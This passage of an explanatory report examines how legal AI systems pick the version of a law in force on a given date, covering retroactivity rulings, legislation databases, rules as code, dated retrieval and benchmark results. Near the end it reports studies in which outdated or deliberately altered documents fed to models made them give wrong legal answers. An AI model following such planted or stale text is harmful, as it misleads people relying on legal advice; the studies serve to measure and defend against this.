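In the United States, new court rulings, by contrast, generally apply to cases that are still pending. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court made it easier for defendants to challenge prosecutors who remove jurors because of their race. Randall Griffith, who is Black, had gone on trial in the same Kentucky court about three months after Batson's trial. The same prosecutor handled the case and removed four of the five Black candidates for the jury. Griffith's case was still pending when the Court decided *Batson*.

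In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that is not yet final, even if the rule breaks sharply with the past. A case becomes final once the defendant has used up all appeals and can no longer ask the Supreme Court to hear it. The Court's main reason was equal treatment, since only chance had made Batson's case, rather than another defendant's, the one in which it announced the rule. For convictions that were already final, Justice Powell suggested looking to the law at the time of conviction. The Court largely adopted that approach two years later in *Teague v. Lane*. According to *Cruel Timing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, it is still disputed whether *Griffith* covers all new federal rules or only those based on the Constitution.

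Civil cases follow a similar rule. Virginia used to tax the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of retired state employees. After the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar Michigan tax in 1989, 421 federal retirees asked Virginia for refunds for earlier years. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, that rule governs all cases still open on direct review, whenever the events took place. The ruling did not guarantee the retirees refunds, because Virginia could choose another remedy that satisfied the Constitution. State courts may have more freedom to limit how far back rulings on their own state's law apply.

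Justice Scalia, concurring in *Harper*, defended the rule with the old view that courts declare what the law already is and leave making new law to legislatures. On that view, a corrected reading was always the right one. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that the law changes when the Court changes its mind. A lawyer with an open case has to follow the majority, whichever view is better.

A legal AI can correctly use a date filter to limit statutes to those in force at the time of the events, but using the same filter for case law would be a mistake; for example, it would have hidden *Batson* from Griffith's lawyer.

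### Rules with an end date

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a certain date unless the legislature extends it. In March 2020, Germany passed a temporary law that let companies hold shareholder meetings online during the pandemic. By mid-2021, section 7 of that law limited the special rules to 2020 and 2021. A draft amendment of September 2021, *Beschlussvorlage Aufbauhilfe 2021* (2021), proposed a later end date. Parliament adopted the change, and the rules ran until 31 August 2022.

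A model trained on text from early 2021 could state the sunset clause correctly and still conclude that an online meeting in April 2022 had no basis in this law. Such an outdated answer is easy to miss because it appears to take the expiry date into account.

A temporary law can still govern acts committed before it expired. The US savings statute treats an expired temporary statute like a repealed one, so liabilities incurred under it survive. German criminal law makes an exception to the milder-law rule for temporary laws, so someone who broke one while it was in force can still face punishment after it expires. Otherwise people could ignore such a law near its end and wait for it to expire.

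### A blood sample of March 2017

The earlier drunk-driver example from Prior and colleagues shows how the governing version of a rule can depend on the exact question. Until 24 August 2017, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure required a judge's order for a blood sample unless waiting would endanger the evidence. Böger and Gellenbeck (2023) explain in *Der Richtervorbehalt bei der körperlichen Untersuchung* that the legislature dropped the requirement for certain traffic offences mainly for practical reasons, because judges usually just decided immediately by telephone.

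The officer gave the order on 3 March 2017, when the old version of the rule was in force. A judge was on duty, and the officer would have lost nothing by waiting, so the order itself was unlawful under that version.

But the driver's lawyer would mostly want to know whether the court can use the blood test. An appeal court in Rostock faced that question in November 2017. A woman had driven a van in December 2016 with a blood alcohol level of 1.26 per mille. At first she agreed to give blood, but she was afraid of needles and kept pulling her arm away, so her consent was doubtful. Nobody had obtained a judge's order. A local court convicted her in May 2017, and section 81a changed while her appeal was pending.

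The Rostock court applied the new version and let the conviction stand. *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen* (Putzke and Putzke, 2018), a commentary on the case, explains the reasoning. The ban on retroactive punishment covers what counts as a crime, and drunk driving was a crime throughout. New rules of procedure apply at once to pending cases unless the legislature provides otherwise, which it had not done here. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the sample had been lawful.

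One serious objection is that taking blood by force intrudes on the body, so the state arguably needs legal authority before it does this, not afterwards. Another is that the ruling in effect uses a later statute to repair an unlawful act, which the legislature may not have wanted. Putzke and Putzke take these objections seriously but side with the court, as most German courts and writers do on changes in procedure. The result depends heavily on classifying section 81a as procedural. The sample had already been taken when the law changed, which would at least make a judge hesitate under a test like the one in *Landgraf*.

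On the Rostock view, two versions of the same section could apply to the March 2017 driver. The order was unlawful under the old version, but a court deciding after August could use the test result under the new one. If the trial and any appeal ended before then, the old version would govern both the order and the use of the result, and the officer's deliberate bypassing of the judge would be a strong argument for excluding the test. So a model that cites the newer law for an older case is not always wrong.

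### Testing the choice of version

Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench to test whether models can make this choice. It contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of them and the Civil Code in the other half. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of provisions the court cited.

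The score for a case is

(provisions the model names in the right version) / (provisions that the court, the model or both name).

Suppose the court cites three provisions from the old statutes. The model names one of them correctly, gives another in its Civil Code version, misses the third and adds an irrelevant fourth. It has one correct answer out of four, so it scores 0.25. If it had found all three provisions but cited each from the Civil Code, it would score zero.

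Huang and colleagues tested nine models, each on four random samples of 100 cases from either half. The table shows the average scores with reasoning switched on, at the highest setting where there was a choice. The last column shows the scores on old-law cases when the models were also given a short reminder about dates.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
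| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

All nine models scored at least 0.70 when the Civil Code applied, but none reached 0.25 when an older statute did. Most errors reflected newer-law bias. Between 69 and 94 percent of each model's errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed, while at most 14 percent were the reverse. Training specifically on law did not prevent this bias in LegalOne, a small legal model.

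The scores probably overstate the practical harm. The Civil Code kept much of the old statutes' content, so citing the wrong version will often lead to the same result, as it did for many of the amended Thai provisions. The answer key is also taken from the court's citations, and judges can pick the wrong version too. Finally, the formula counts provisions but the study matches versions by whole statute, so it is somewhat unclear how exact a citation has to be.

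### Why models choose the newer law

Ignorance of the old law does not seem to be the main cause. In one 50-question quiz, the models read provisions and chose whether each came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. They got between 88 and 100 percent right. In a second quiz, on the Supreme People's Court's rules about which law applies when, they all scored above 80 percent.

The second quiz is weaker evidence than it looks. It has only 16 two-option questions, and a model that knew ten answers and guessed the other six would average 13 right, or 81 percent. The questions also state the timing, for example that the facts arose before the Code took effect. In a real case the model has to notice that the timing matters, and it seems to fail at this.

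Huang and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. GPT-5.4's old-law score rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at every setting. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, had the best old-law score of all at 0.292, while its reasoning version scored 0.020.

A reminder to consider the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity helped much more, though it didn't state any rule. Gemini's score rose from 0.135 to 0.474 and Qwen3-80B's from 0.028 to 0.386. A longer version that also explained the rules raised Qwen3-80B to 0.512 but added little for some other models, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.156 with it. Models that answer without reasoning mostly gained little, and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B got worse, so the reminder seems to work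 by giving reasoning models something to reason about.

Huang and colleagues also measured how certain four of the models were of each next token when writing about versions of the law. They used entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is about 0.06 if a model gives one token a 99 percent probability and another 1 percent, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. With the longer reminder, Qwen3-30B's average entropy at those points rose from 0.315 to 0.462. This fits the idea that models normally settle on the newer law too quickly and the reminder makes them reconsider. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, higher entropy does not prove that a model weighed more alternatives.

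Newer-law bias is compatible with the earlier point that old wording appears more often in the training text, if a model tends to have one default version of each rule. For a recent amendment, the default is the old wording, which gives outdated answers. For the Civil Code, the default is the new law, because the Code had been in force for years by the time developers trained these models and a great deal of text presents it as the law that replaced the old statutes. TALD-Bench covers only this one famous change in one country, and the German evidence on such a bias is mixed, so it would be rash to expect a gap this large for an obscure amendment.

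The wording of the test may add to the gap. The question in the prompt is which provisions should apply "if you encounter the following legal case", and a model could interpret that as a question about today's law. A good lawyer would still notice the dates in the facts, but the wording could partly explain why a simple reminder has such a large effect.

Huang and colleagues report the effect of the reminder only for old-law cases, which is the most important gap in their results. A reminder that pushed a model towards older statutes would raise those scores too, while making new-law cases worse. Results for newer models suggest that reasoning, at least, involves such a trade-off. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 0.410 and 0.682. Its average over the two halves rose from 0.46 to 0.55, but its loss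 on new-law cases was more than a third the size of its gain on old-law cases. For GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, the loss was about two thirds the size of the gain.

The benchmark splits its cases evenly between old and new law, so its overall scores don't show how reasoning would affect an operator whose users ask mostly about one of them. If nine out of ten users' questions fell under the current law, GPT-5.6 Sol would average 0.72 without reasoning and only 0.65 with it. A reminder could have the same drawback, so an operator should test it on both kinds of case, in roughly the proportions users bring them, before adding it to a system prompt.

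## Official legislation that computers can read and date

A person or program needs a dated list of a rule's versions to work out which one governs a case. The provision itself rarely includes these dates. The new section 574b of the German Civil Code doesn't include the date from which an email is enough, and the old version didn't include its own end date. Those dates are in the amending act and its commencement clause, so someone has to combine the documents to make the list.

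To make legislation usable by software, a publisher needs to give each provision a permanent identifier and each version of that provision a validity period. It also helps to record amendments as operations on the text, such as replacing one word with another, because a program can then rebuild any version and check the result. Finally, users need proof that a file came from the official publisher and that nobody has altered it.

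### Identifiers for acts and versions

Akoma Ntoso is an international standard for legal documents in XML, a text format that labels each part of a document with tags. Palmirani, one of the standard's editors, says it began with a United Nations project to support African parliaments. The software standards body OASIS ratified it in 2018.

The standard separates an act from its versions. Palmirani, Sperberg and colleagues (2018), in *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0*, give the example of act number 10 of 22 November 2011, which has the identifier

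/akn/un/act/2011-11-22/10

The English version in force on 19 December 2013 has the same identifier, with "/eng@2013-12-19" added at the end. An identifier must never change and must be based on fixed properties of the act, so that two people working separately would produce the same one.

When one statute cites another, the link normally goes to the act and not to a particular version, so a program that follows the link still has to choose a date.

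The EU and a number of European countries use a similar scheme, the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), which takes the form of a web address. A publisher can add an ELI to an Akoma Ntoso file as an alias, as Palmirani and colleagues show for the UK's Childcare Act 2016. The US House of Representatives publishes the US Code in an XML format called United States Legislative Markup, which also uses identifiers, such as /us/usc/t26/s121 for section 121 of the federal tax code.

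### One amendment as data

The German act of 2024 changed section 574b with a single line. In Akoma Ntoso, a record of that edit would contain roughly the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | substitution |
| Source | the line of the 2024 act that orders the change |
| Destination | Civil Code, section 574b(1), first sentence |
| Old text | "schriftlich" |
| New text | "in Textform" |
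| Date | 1 January 2025 |

Software can use this to produce the consolidated text, which is the statute with all its amendments included. It finds the destination, checks that the old word is there and replaces it with the new words. It then gives the old version an end date and the new version a start date, and adds the amending act to a list of events in the Civil Code's history. One file can hold both versions of the section, so a program can pick the right one for an email from November 2024 or February 2025.

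An act may order a change without making clear exactly where it goes. Akoma Ntoso has a flag for instructions too incomplete for software to apply, and an editor then has to decide how to apply them. When an act renumbers provisions, the record keeps the old identifier, so software can connect the former section 556(4) with the current section 556(5).

One start date and one end date are not enough to record when some laws are in force. Part I of the UK's *Criminal Justice (International Co-operation) Act 1990* came into force for certain purposes on 23 April 1991 and for all purposes on 10 June. If a program can store only "in force" or "not in force", either value would be wrong for some cases during the seven weeks in between.

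Transitional clauses cause a similar problem. Akoma Ntoso offers a second pair of dates for the period when a text has effects, which can differ from the period when it is in force. This helps with the old wording of the German Stock Corporation Act, which still governed the 2015 accounts after new wording replaced it. But in March 2016 both wordings had effects, so a program would need the financial year as well as the date to choose between them.

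### How far behind the official texts are

The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is a free online compilation of the rules of American federal agencies. Its British counterpart, legislation.gov.uk, covers both statutes and regulations and is run by the National Archives. The table compares the two with the official edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The figures come from eCFR's *Reader Aids*, legislation.gov.uk's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* and, for the official edition, the legal blog post *Citing the Code of Federal Regulations*.

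| Service | Delay | Past versions | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCFR | about two business days | back to January 2017 | unofficial |
| Official American edition | over five months for one 2017 volume | one edition a year | official |
| legislation.gov.uk | three months at most, as a target | for most older acts, back to February 1991 | official for newly enacted texts; its editors prepare the amended ones |

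In the American case, the text with the most legal authority is also the most out of date. Courts treat the official edition as prima facie evidence, meaning they accept its wording unless someone shows that it is wrong. But the NRC (2023), the American nuclear regulator, explains that readers have to combine that edition with the Federal Register, the daily gazette, to find the latest version of a rule. The eCFR's editors have already combined them, but eCFR's *What is the legal status of this publication?* advises anyone doing legal research to verify the result against the official sources.

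An amendment to the Department of Homeland Security's rules on disclosing records shows how federal rules normally change. The Federal Register published it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 21.30 General*, requires such documents to state clearly when they take effect. Until 22 January, the eCFR kept the old text and linked to the coming change. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026) lists the new text among the insertions for that date. An agency can still correct, delay or withdraw an amendment after the eCFR links to it.

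The eCFR is fast and keeps dated versions, so it looks ideal for an AI system. But according to the eCFR's own guidance, its dates have several traps:

- If part of a new rule takes effect later than the rest, the editors insert the later part straight away and put a note at the end of the section. A program that strips out notes would then present future law as current.
- If two amendments to the same volume take effect on a Saturday and the following Monday, both get Monday's date.
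- When an agency revises a rule to carry out a court judgment, the revised text has the same amendment date as the original rule. The date then gives no sign that the text has changed.
- Rules that last less than a year do not appear at all, so a chatbot that relied on the eCFR would miss a short emergency rule.

A program can also misinterpret a correct date. Title 1 of the regulations was up to date as of 6 August 2026 but had last been amended on 29 December 2022. Software that used the amendment date to judge whether the text was current would wrongly discard it.

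The British service is more open about its delays. Notes under each provision give the authority for every change. A note in the *Finance Act 1965*, for example, records that the Finance Act 1969 repealed section 1. If the editors know of an amendment but have not yet added it to the text, they say so in a notice at the top, as they do for the *Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations* (2000). If the text is up to date, the notice gives a date. The one for the *New Towns Act 1981* states that the text includes all changes "known to be in force on or before 12 August 2026".

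The warning covers only known changes, and the editors typically need four to eight weeks to list the effects of new legislation. If an act changes the law on the day it becomes law, the old wording could therefore stay online for weeks with no warning above it. The dated views also leave out the list of outstanding changes, which appears only with the latest version, as a notice on the *Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994* explains. A program that fetches the law as of last month should therefore also fetch the latest version and read the notice there.

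The editors keep all acts up to date, but among regulations, they promise this only for those from 2014 onwards (2011 in Northern Ireland) and a selection of older ones. The site has no past versions of some older regulations that the government has fully revoked, although a dispute about earlier events could still depend on them.

Readers still have to trust the editors of any of these services. Palmirani and colleagues treat every electronic conversion as less authoritative than the official form, which settles any doubt about the wording. A publisher can put a digital signature in an Akoma Ntoso file, but the signature proves only who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. If an editor put an amendment in the wrong place, the signed file would still contain the mistake.

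### Germany's missing archive

Germany has offered much less. Its free government site, Gesetze im Internet, has only the current consolidated texts. Prior and colleagues explain that Germany had no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable archive of past consolidated statutes, so they took the dated versions for their test questions from buzer.de, a private site.

This has partly changed. In October 2022 the government told parliament that a new portal would start at the end of 2024 and contain all federal law since the spring of 1990, without gaps (Deutscher Bundestag, *Elektronische Gesetzgebung, Rechtsinformationen im Netz und Weiterentwicklung des Portals gesetze-im-internet.de*, 2022). Däubler and Ihlefeld report in *NeuRIS* that a test version appeared in April 2025, with an open interface that lets other software fetch the data. The portal will include past and future versions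 of the law and is now due to be completed in 2028, according to *New Legal Information Portal*, a page by DigitalService, the state-owned company building it.

The portal would give Germany a machine-readable history of its federal law, but the text would probably not be official. In the same 2022 answer, the government ruled out making the consolidated texts official, signing them digitally or accepting liability for errors in them. For section 574b, the official source would still be the one-line instruction in the gazette, and a court that doubted the portal's wording would have to go back to that line and redo the edit. If the plans hold, German federal law online would have roughly the same legal standing as American regulations in the eCFR, which is also unofficial, with 27 more years of history.

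How quickly the portal adds amendments will depend partly on how it receives them. Rosenbaum (2023), in *E-Verkündung*, described a process in which one office still passed texts to another by hand. The plan was to use a German version of Akoma Ntoso from first draft to publication and to launch new publishing software in 2026. In October 2024, the government reported that federal lawmaking still ran on many different software systems (Deutscher Bundestag, *Eckpunkte zur einheitlichen Nutzung der E-Gesetzgebung*, 2024).

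### Legislation as a program

Even a perfect database gives only the text of a rule, and the reader still has to apply it. In an approach called rules as code, lawyers and programmers also write the legislation as a program that computes the answer. This suits taxes and benefits best, because those rules are largely arithmetic. Tools for it include OpenFisca, an open-source package, and Catala, a programming language. According to OCaml's description of the software, *Catala*, users annotate each line of a statute with code that expresses its meaning.

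Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this translation. One example concerns an amount that goes into the calculation of a French housing benefit. In plain English, the date condition in the human-written code amounts to this:

if 1 January 2023 ≤ date < 1 October 2023, then amount = €8,181

The €8,181 amount applies to calculations for September 2023 but not for October. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote almost the same code but set the amount to expire on 31 December, so its program would have used an expired figure for the last three months of the year.

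Lorenzo and colleagues found similar errors elsewhere. In one case the model got the start date right but invented an end date that the provision did not contain. No model could reliably determine the end date from that text alone, because a rule's end date often comes from an amendment written after the rule is passed. A database with validity periods would supply the missing date, so rules as code depends on the same version records as everything else in this area.

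In the test of 89 provisions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced grammatically valid Catala for only 2 percent when given no examples, which is unsurprising for such a rare language. With 16 examples in its input, it reached 89 percent. The best open-weight models reached 93 percent after further training on 416 provisions.

These percentages show only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The other scores measure how closely the code resembles the human version, which can mislead. As with recited statutes, a small but decisive error, such as a wrong end date, barely lowers the score. In another example, a model lost points for writing "up to 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May", although the two mean the same. Lorenzo and colleagues did not check whether the programs compute the right amounts, and they do not recommend using the code without human editing. The stronger models now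 available would probably score higher, but a better test would run the programs on dated cases and compare the results in euros.

The alternative is to have a model work out the tax itself. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of mid-2025 all the information they needed for a set of simplified American tax returns. The models got fewer than a third right. They misused the tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. Newer models are much better at calculation, so that figure is mostly of historical interest. The lasting advantage of a program is that it gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes that a hand-written logic program perfectly solves SARA, a set of tax problems that language models had struggled with.

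### Vague terms and conflicting texts

One objection to rules as code is that many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that their limits are unclear and people must judge whether they apply. A program can compare dates, but it can't compute whether losing a flat would be a hardship for a tenant. The usual reply is that a person decides the vague point and the program does the rest. Lorenzo and colleagues note that a 1986 project, which turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program, worked this way. This is a good answer for a benefit formula with one vague condition, but a poor one for the tenant's objection, because most of that dispute is about hardship.

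Anyone who writes law as code must also commit to one reading of it, even where lawyers disagree. Lorenzo and colleagues accept this as a drawback, but argue that working out a single reading in full exposes gaps and contradictions in the text. An agency has to choose a reading anyway before it can pay anyone. But claimants may never learn that there was a choice, which is a reason to publish the code and mark the disputed points.

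If the code and the statute differ, the statute should prevail because the legislature passed it, unless the legislature enacted the code itself. In practice, though, an agency pays what its software calculates until somebody notices a mistake. The French tax administration has used such software since the 1990s.

Supporters of Catala can reply that the problem exists already. In an article in Communications of the ACM, the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky says that ordinary tax software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way", and the article adds that official tax forms are not a direct translation of the law either. In Catala, the statute and the code stand next to each other, so a lawyer can compare them line by line. The language's designers also report in *Catala*, the paper that introduced it, that they proved the core steps of its compiler correct. (A compiler turns what a programmer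 writes into something a computer can run.)

That proof covers only the step from Catala to the running program, not the step from the statute to Catala, where the wrong date for the housing benefit came in. The proof also doesn't keep the program current. Translating a single section of tax law takes hours, the French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and parliament amends it often. If nobody updates the program after an amendment, it will give an outdated answer, as a language model would.

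## Retrieving the law as it stood on a given date

Once a database holds the validity period of every version, software can pick the right version before the model reads anything. For the tenant who emailed an objection on 20 February 2025, this dated retrieval would take five steps:

1. Extract the date of the decisive event from the question, here 20 February 2025.
2. Drop every version of every provision that was not in force on that date. The old section 574b, which required writing, goes at this point.
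3. Search the remaining provisions for those relevant to the question.
4. Give the model the full text of the best matches, since an exception may be in a paragraph that the search did not match.
5. Have the model state the version and the source in its answer, for example "section 574b(1) of the Civil Code, as in force since 1 January 2025", so that the user can check both.

The second step has to be a strict filter because the search in the third step barely distinguishes between versions. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) note in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* that successive versions of an article in the French tax code often differ by a single rate or threshold. A similarity search scores them as almost equally relevant, and they usually share an article number too.

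### A search agent for Chinese law

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind called LegalSearch-R1. It is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools over several rounds before it answers, and runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Its tools are a web search, a page reader and a database containing every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes, with the validity period of each version.

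When the agent queries the database, a second language model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal keywords from the query. Software then keeps only the articles whose validity periods overlap with those dates, and ranks them in three ways. The first ranking looks for exact keywords. The second compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The third, BM25, is an older method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A formula called reciprocal rank fusion combines the three:

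score = 3/(60 + r₁) + 2/(60 + r₂) + 1/(60 + r₃)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the article's positions in the keyword, embedding and BM25 rankings. An article ranked first, fourth and tenth scores 3/61 + 2/64 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0947. One ranked fifth, first and first scores slightly higher, at 3/65 + 2/61 + 1/61 ≈ 0.0953, even though the keyword ranking has the most weight. The constant 60 keeps any single ranking from dominating.

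The formula also shows why the filter must run first. If a superseded version is first in all three rankings and the governing version is second, they score 0.0984 and 0.0968, so the agent would probably receive both, with the wrong one on top.

The filter can only be as precise as the date in the query. If a query gives just a year, the system turns it into a range from 1 January to 31 December, and every version in force at any time that year passes the filter. For a blood sample taken "in 2017", a German system built this way would return both the version of section 81a that required a judge's order and the version that didn't.

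In one published example, a couple made a notarized will in 2002 and a conflicting audio-recorded one in 2004, the year they both died. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, a recorded will could not override a notarized one. Under the Civil Code of 2021, the latest will prevails. The agent correctly applied the old law, and Fan and colleagues write that the filter had returned that law instead of the Civil Code. But the log they print for the queries about 2004 includes an article of the Civil Code, marked as effective from 1 January 2021. The filter seems to have let it through, and the agent got the case right partly because it had already found the rule change described on a web page.

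### Training the agent to search with dates

A date filter does nothing if the agent leaves the date out of its query. Fan and colleagues addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The agent attempted each of 3,584 training questions eight times per round. An attempt earned 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise, and the training software compared it with the other seven:

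advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. An extra term strengthens the signal where the model was unsure what to write next, which often happens while it plans a search.

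Training did not directly reward using dates, but searches with the right date led to the right answer more often. During training, the number of queries with a date rose from about 100 to more than 250 per measurement. On test questions from the tasks it had trained on, the agent made 502 such queries, compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents based on small Qwen models. Training may not be the only cause, since the agent's tool descriptions include sample queries with years in them.

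The agent scored 96.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when reciting an article as it stood on a given date. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working from memory, scored 63.3. On average over all seven tasks, the agent led by 55.9 to 50.6, but without the recitation task the averages are 49.1 and 48.4. Nearly the whole lead therefore comes from a task that amounts to looking up a text. Accurate lookup is useful, but these results don't show that dated retrieval made the agent much better at predicting charges or analysing cases.

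Fan and colleagues also compared how well models recite different versions from memory, using amendments from 2000 to 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on older and newer ones. They describe those years as close to the models' training cutoffs. Several of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their real cutoffs are probably later. If so, the peak would fit the earlier finding that there is less training text from the last years before a cutoff.

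### The German test

The study by Prior and colleagues, the source of the tenant, driver and auditor cases, is the most direct comparison of dated retrieval with the alternatives. A language model wrote 697 questions from old and new versions of six German statutes, and a lawyer and two senior law students reviewed them and accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments after November 2024 and 113 on a version that has since been replaced. The other 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

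Five models answered questions in four settings: unaided, with web search, and with two forms of dated retrieval. In both forms, a simple text pattern finds the date in the question, the model names the relevant statute, and software removes the versions not in force on that date. One form then finds provisions by comparing embeddings, and the other lets the model choose them from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks for the outcome.

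| Questions | Model | Unaided | Web search | Dated, by embeddings | Dated, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent amendments | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Older law | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Older law | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Older law | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
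| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

Dated retrieval beat web search in every row, and its two forms performed about equally well. On recent amendments, none of ChatGPT-5.1's unaided answers had fully correct reasoning, so its 40 percent of correct outcomes is mostly luck. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and guessing would get about half of those right. With dated retrieval, 46 to 50 percent of its answers had fully correct reasoning, but many that reached the correct outcome still had a flaw in the argument.

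The unaided scores may be a little too low, because the prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, and the unaided setting provided none. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions, which was arguably the right response. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, so refusals do not explain its result.

Refusals also account for some of the failures with dated retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions with several provisions when it searched by embeddings, presumably often because the search had missed something it needed.

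Web search did not reliably help. It nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on older law but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's. Prior and colleagues also split the historical questions at 30 October 2014, the middle of their date range. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the more recent half. The two halves did not differ significantly in any other setting. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour newer pages and so return the current version of a statute. The web may also have fewer pages about the law of 2006.

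To check that the date filter was responsible for the gains, they removed it for some of the questions and kept the rest of the system. They report that accuracy fell substantially but give no figures. Figures would have been useful, because the comparison with web search changes both the dates and the quality of the source.

Another language model graded the answers, and a legal expert independently scored 192 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for whether an answer cited the right provisions, so the outcome figures are the most trustworthy. Cymbler and colleagues object that a model used as a judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect, though here the judge could compare each answer with one that the reviewers had approved.

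Cymbler and colleagues' own French study needs no judges because it asks for numbers, such as the standard rate of corporate tax for 2018 (33⅓ percent, now 25). Eleven models answered 209 questions about less familiar figures. On average, they got 3.0 percent right unaided, 2.7 percent with the current text of the correct article, and 98.3 percent with dated retrieval. The two low figures mean little because the researchers had removed every question that any model could answer from memory, and for all but one of the remaining questions, the current text no longer contained the answer.

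The 98.3 percent result shows that the method can work almost perfectly when a question states its date and asks for one figure. The question also named the article in 84 percent of cases. The team works for two companies, Talia and Databricks, but has published its data and code. The German questions are closer to legal work because the model also has to apply the rule. Dated retrieval still failed on at least one in eight of them.

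All of these tests assume that the version in force on the stated date governs. A system for real cases would also have to retrieve transitional clauses.

### When the text contradicts the model's training

Dated retrieval often gives a model text that contradicts what it learned in training. A model trained mostly on the old section 574b has to apply the new rule that an email is enough, and one trained on the Civil Code has to apply the statute that preceded it.

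Current models usually follow the text they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false statements about trivia, such as the wrong director for a film. When the statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 percent. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85 and 84 percent. For the best-known facts they were 72 and 71 percent.

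Instructions made the biggest difference in whether the models followed the document. All five followed it every time when told to use only the document, but between 6 and 71 percent of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

These results come from trivia questions, not law, but they suggest that a legal AI system should retrieve the relevant text before the model first answers and tell the model to rely on it. A famous rule that has just changed may be the hardest case. A conflict between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training can also do harm when the model doesn't openly reject the text. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts lowered performance on every kind of task that required knowledge.

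Models also defer to outdated text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 100 of them legal. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document. In one experiment, this made 30 percent of Llama's answers and 37 percent of Qwen's wrong. Telling the models to follow the document, which helps when the database is right, roughly doubled these figures to 66 and 75 percent.

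*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger swing with multiple-choice questions on how EU laws affect one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5 percent right from memory and 97.5 percent with the correct documents. When the researchers altered the documents, for example by changing an effective date, it got 14.0 percent, which is worse than guessing, even though the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading text. The alterations were designed to mislead, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary old copy of a statute. Larger models were not safer, and some small ones were misled less often.

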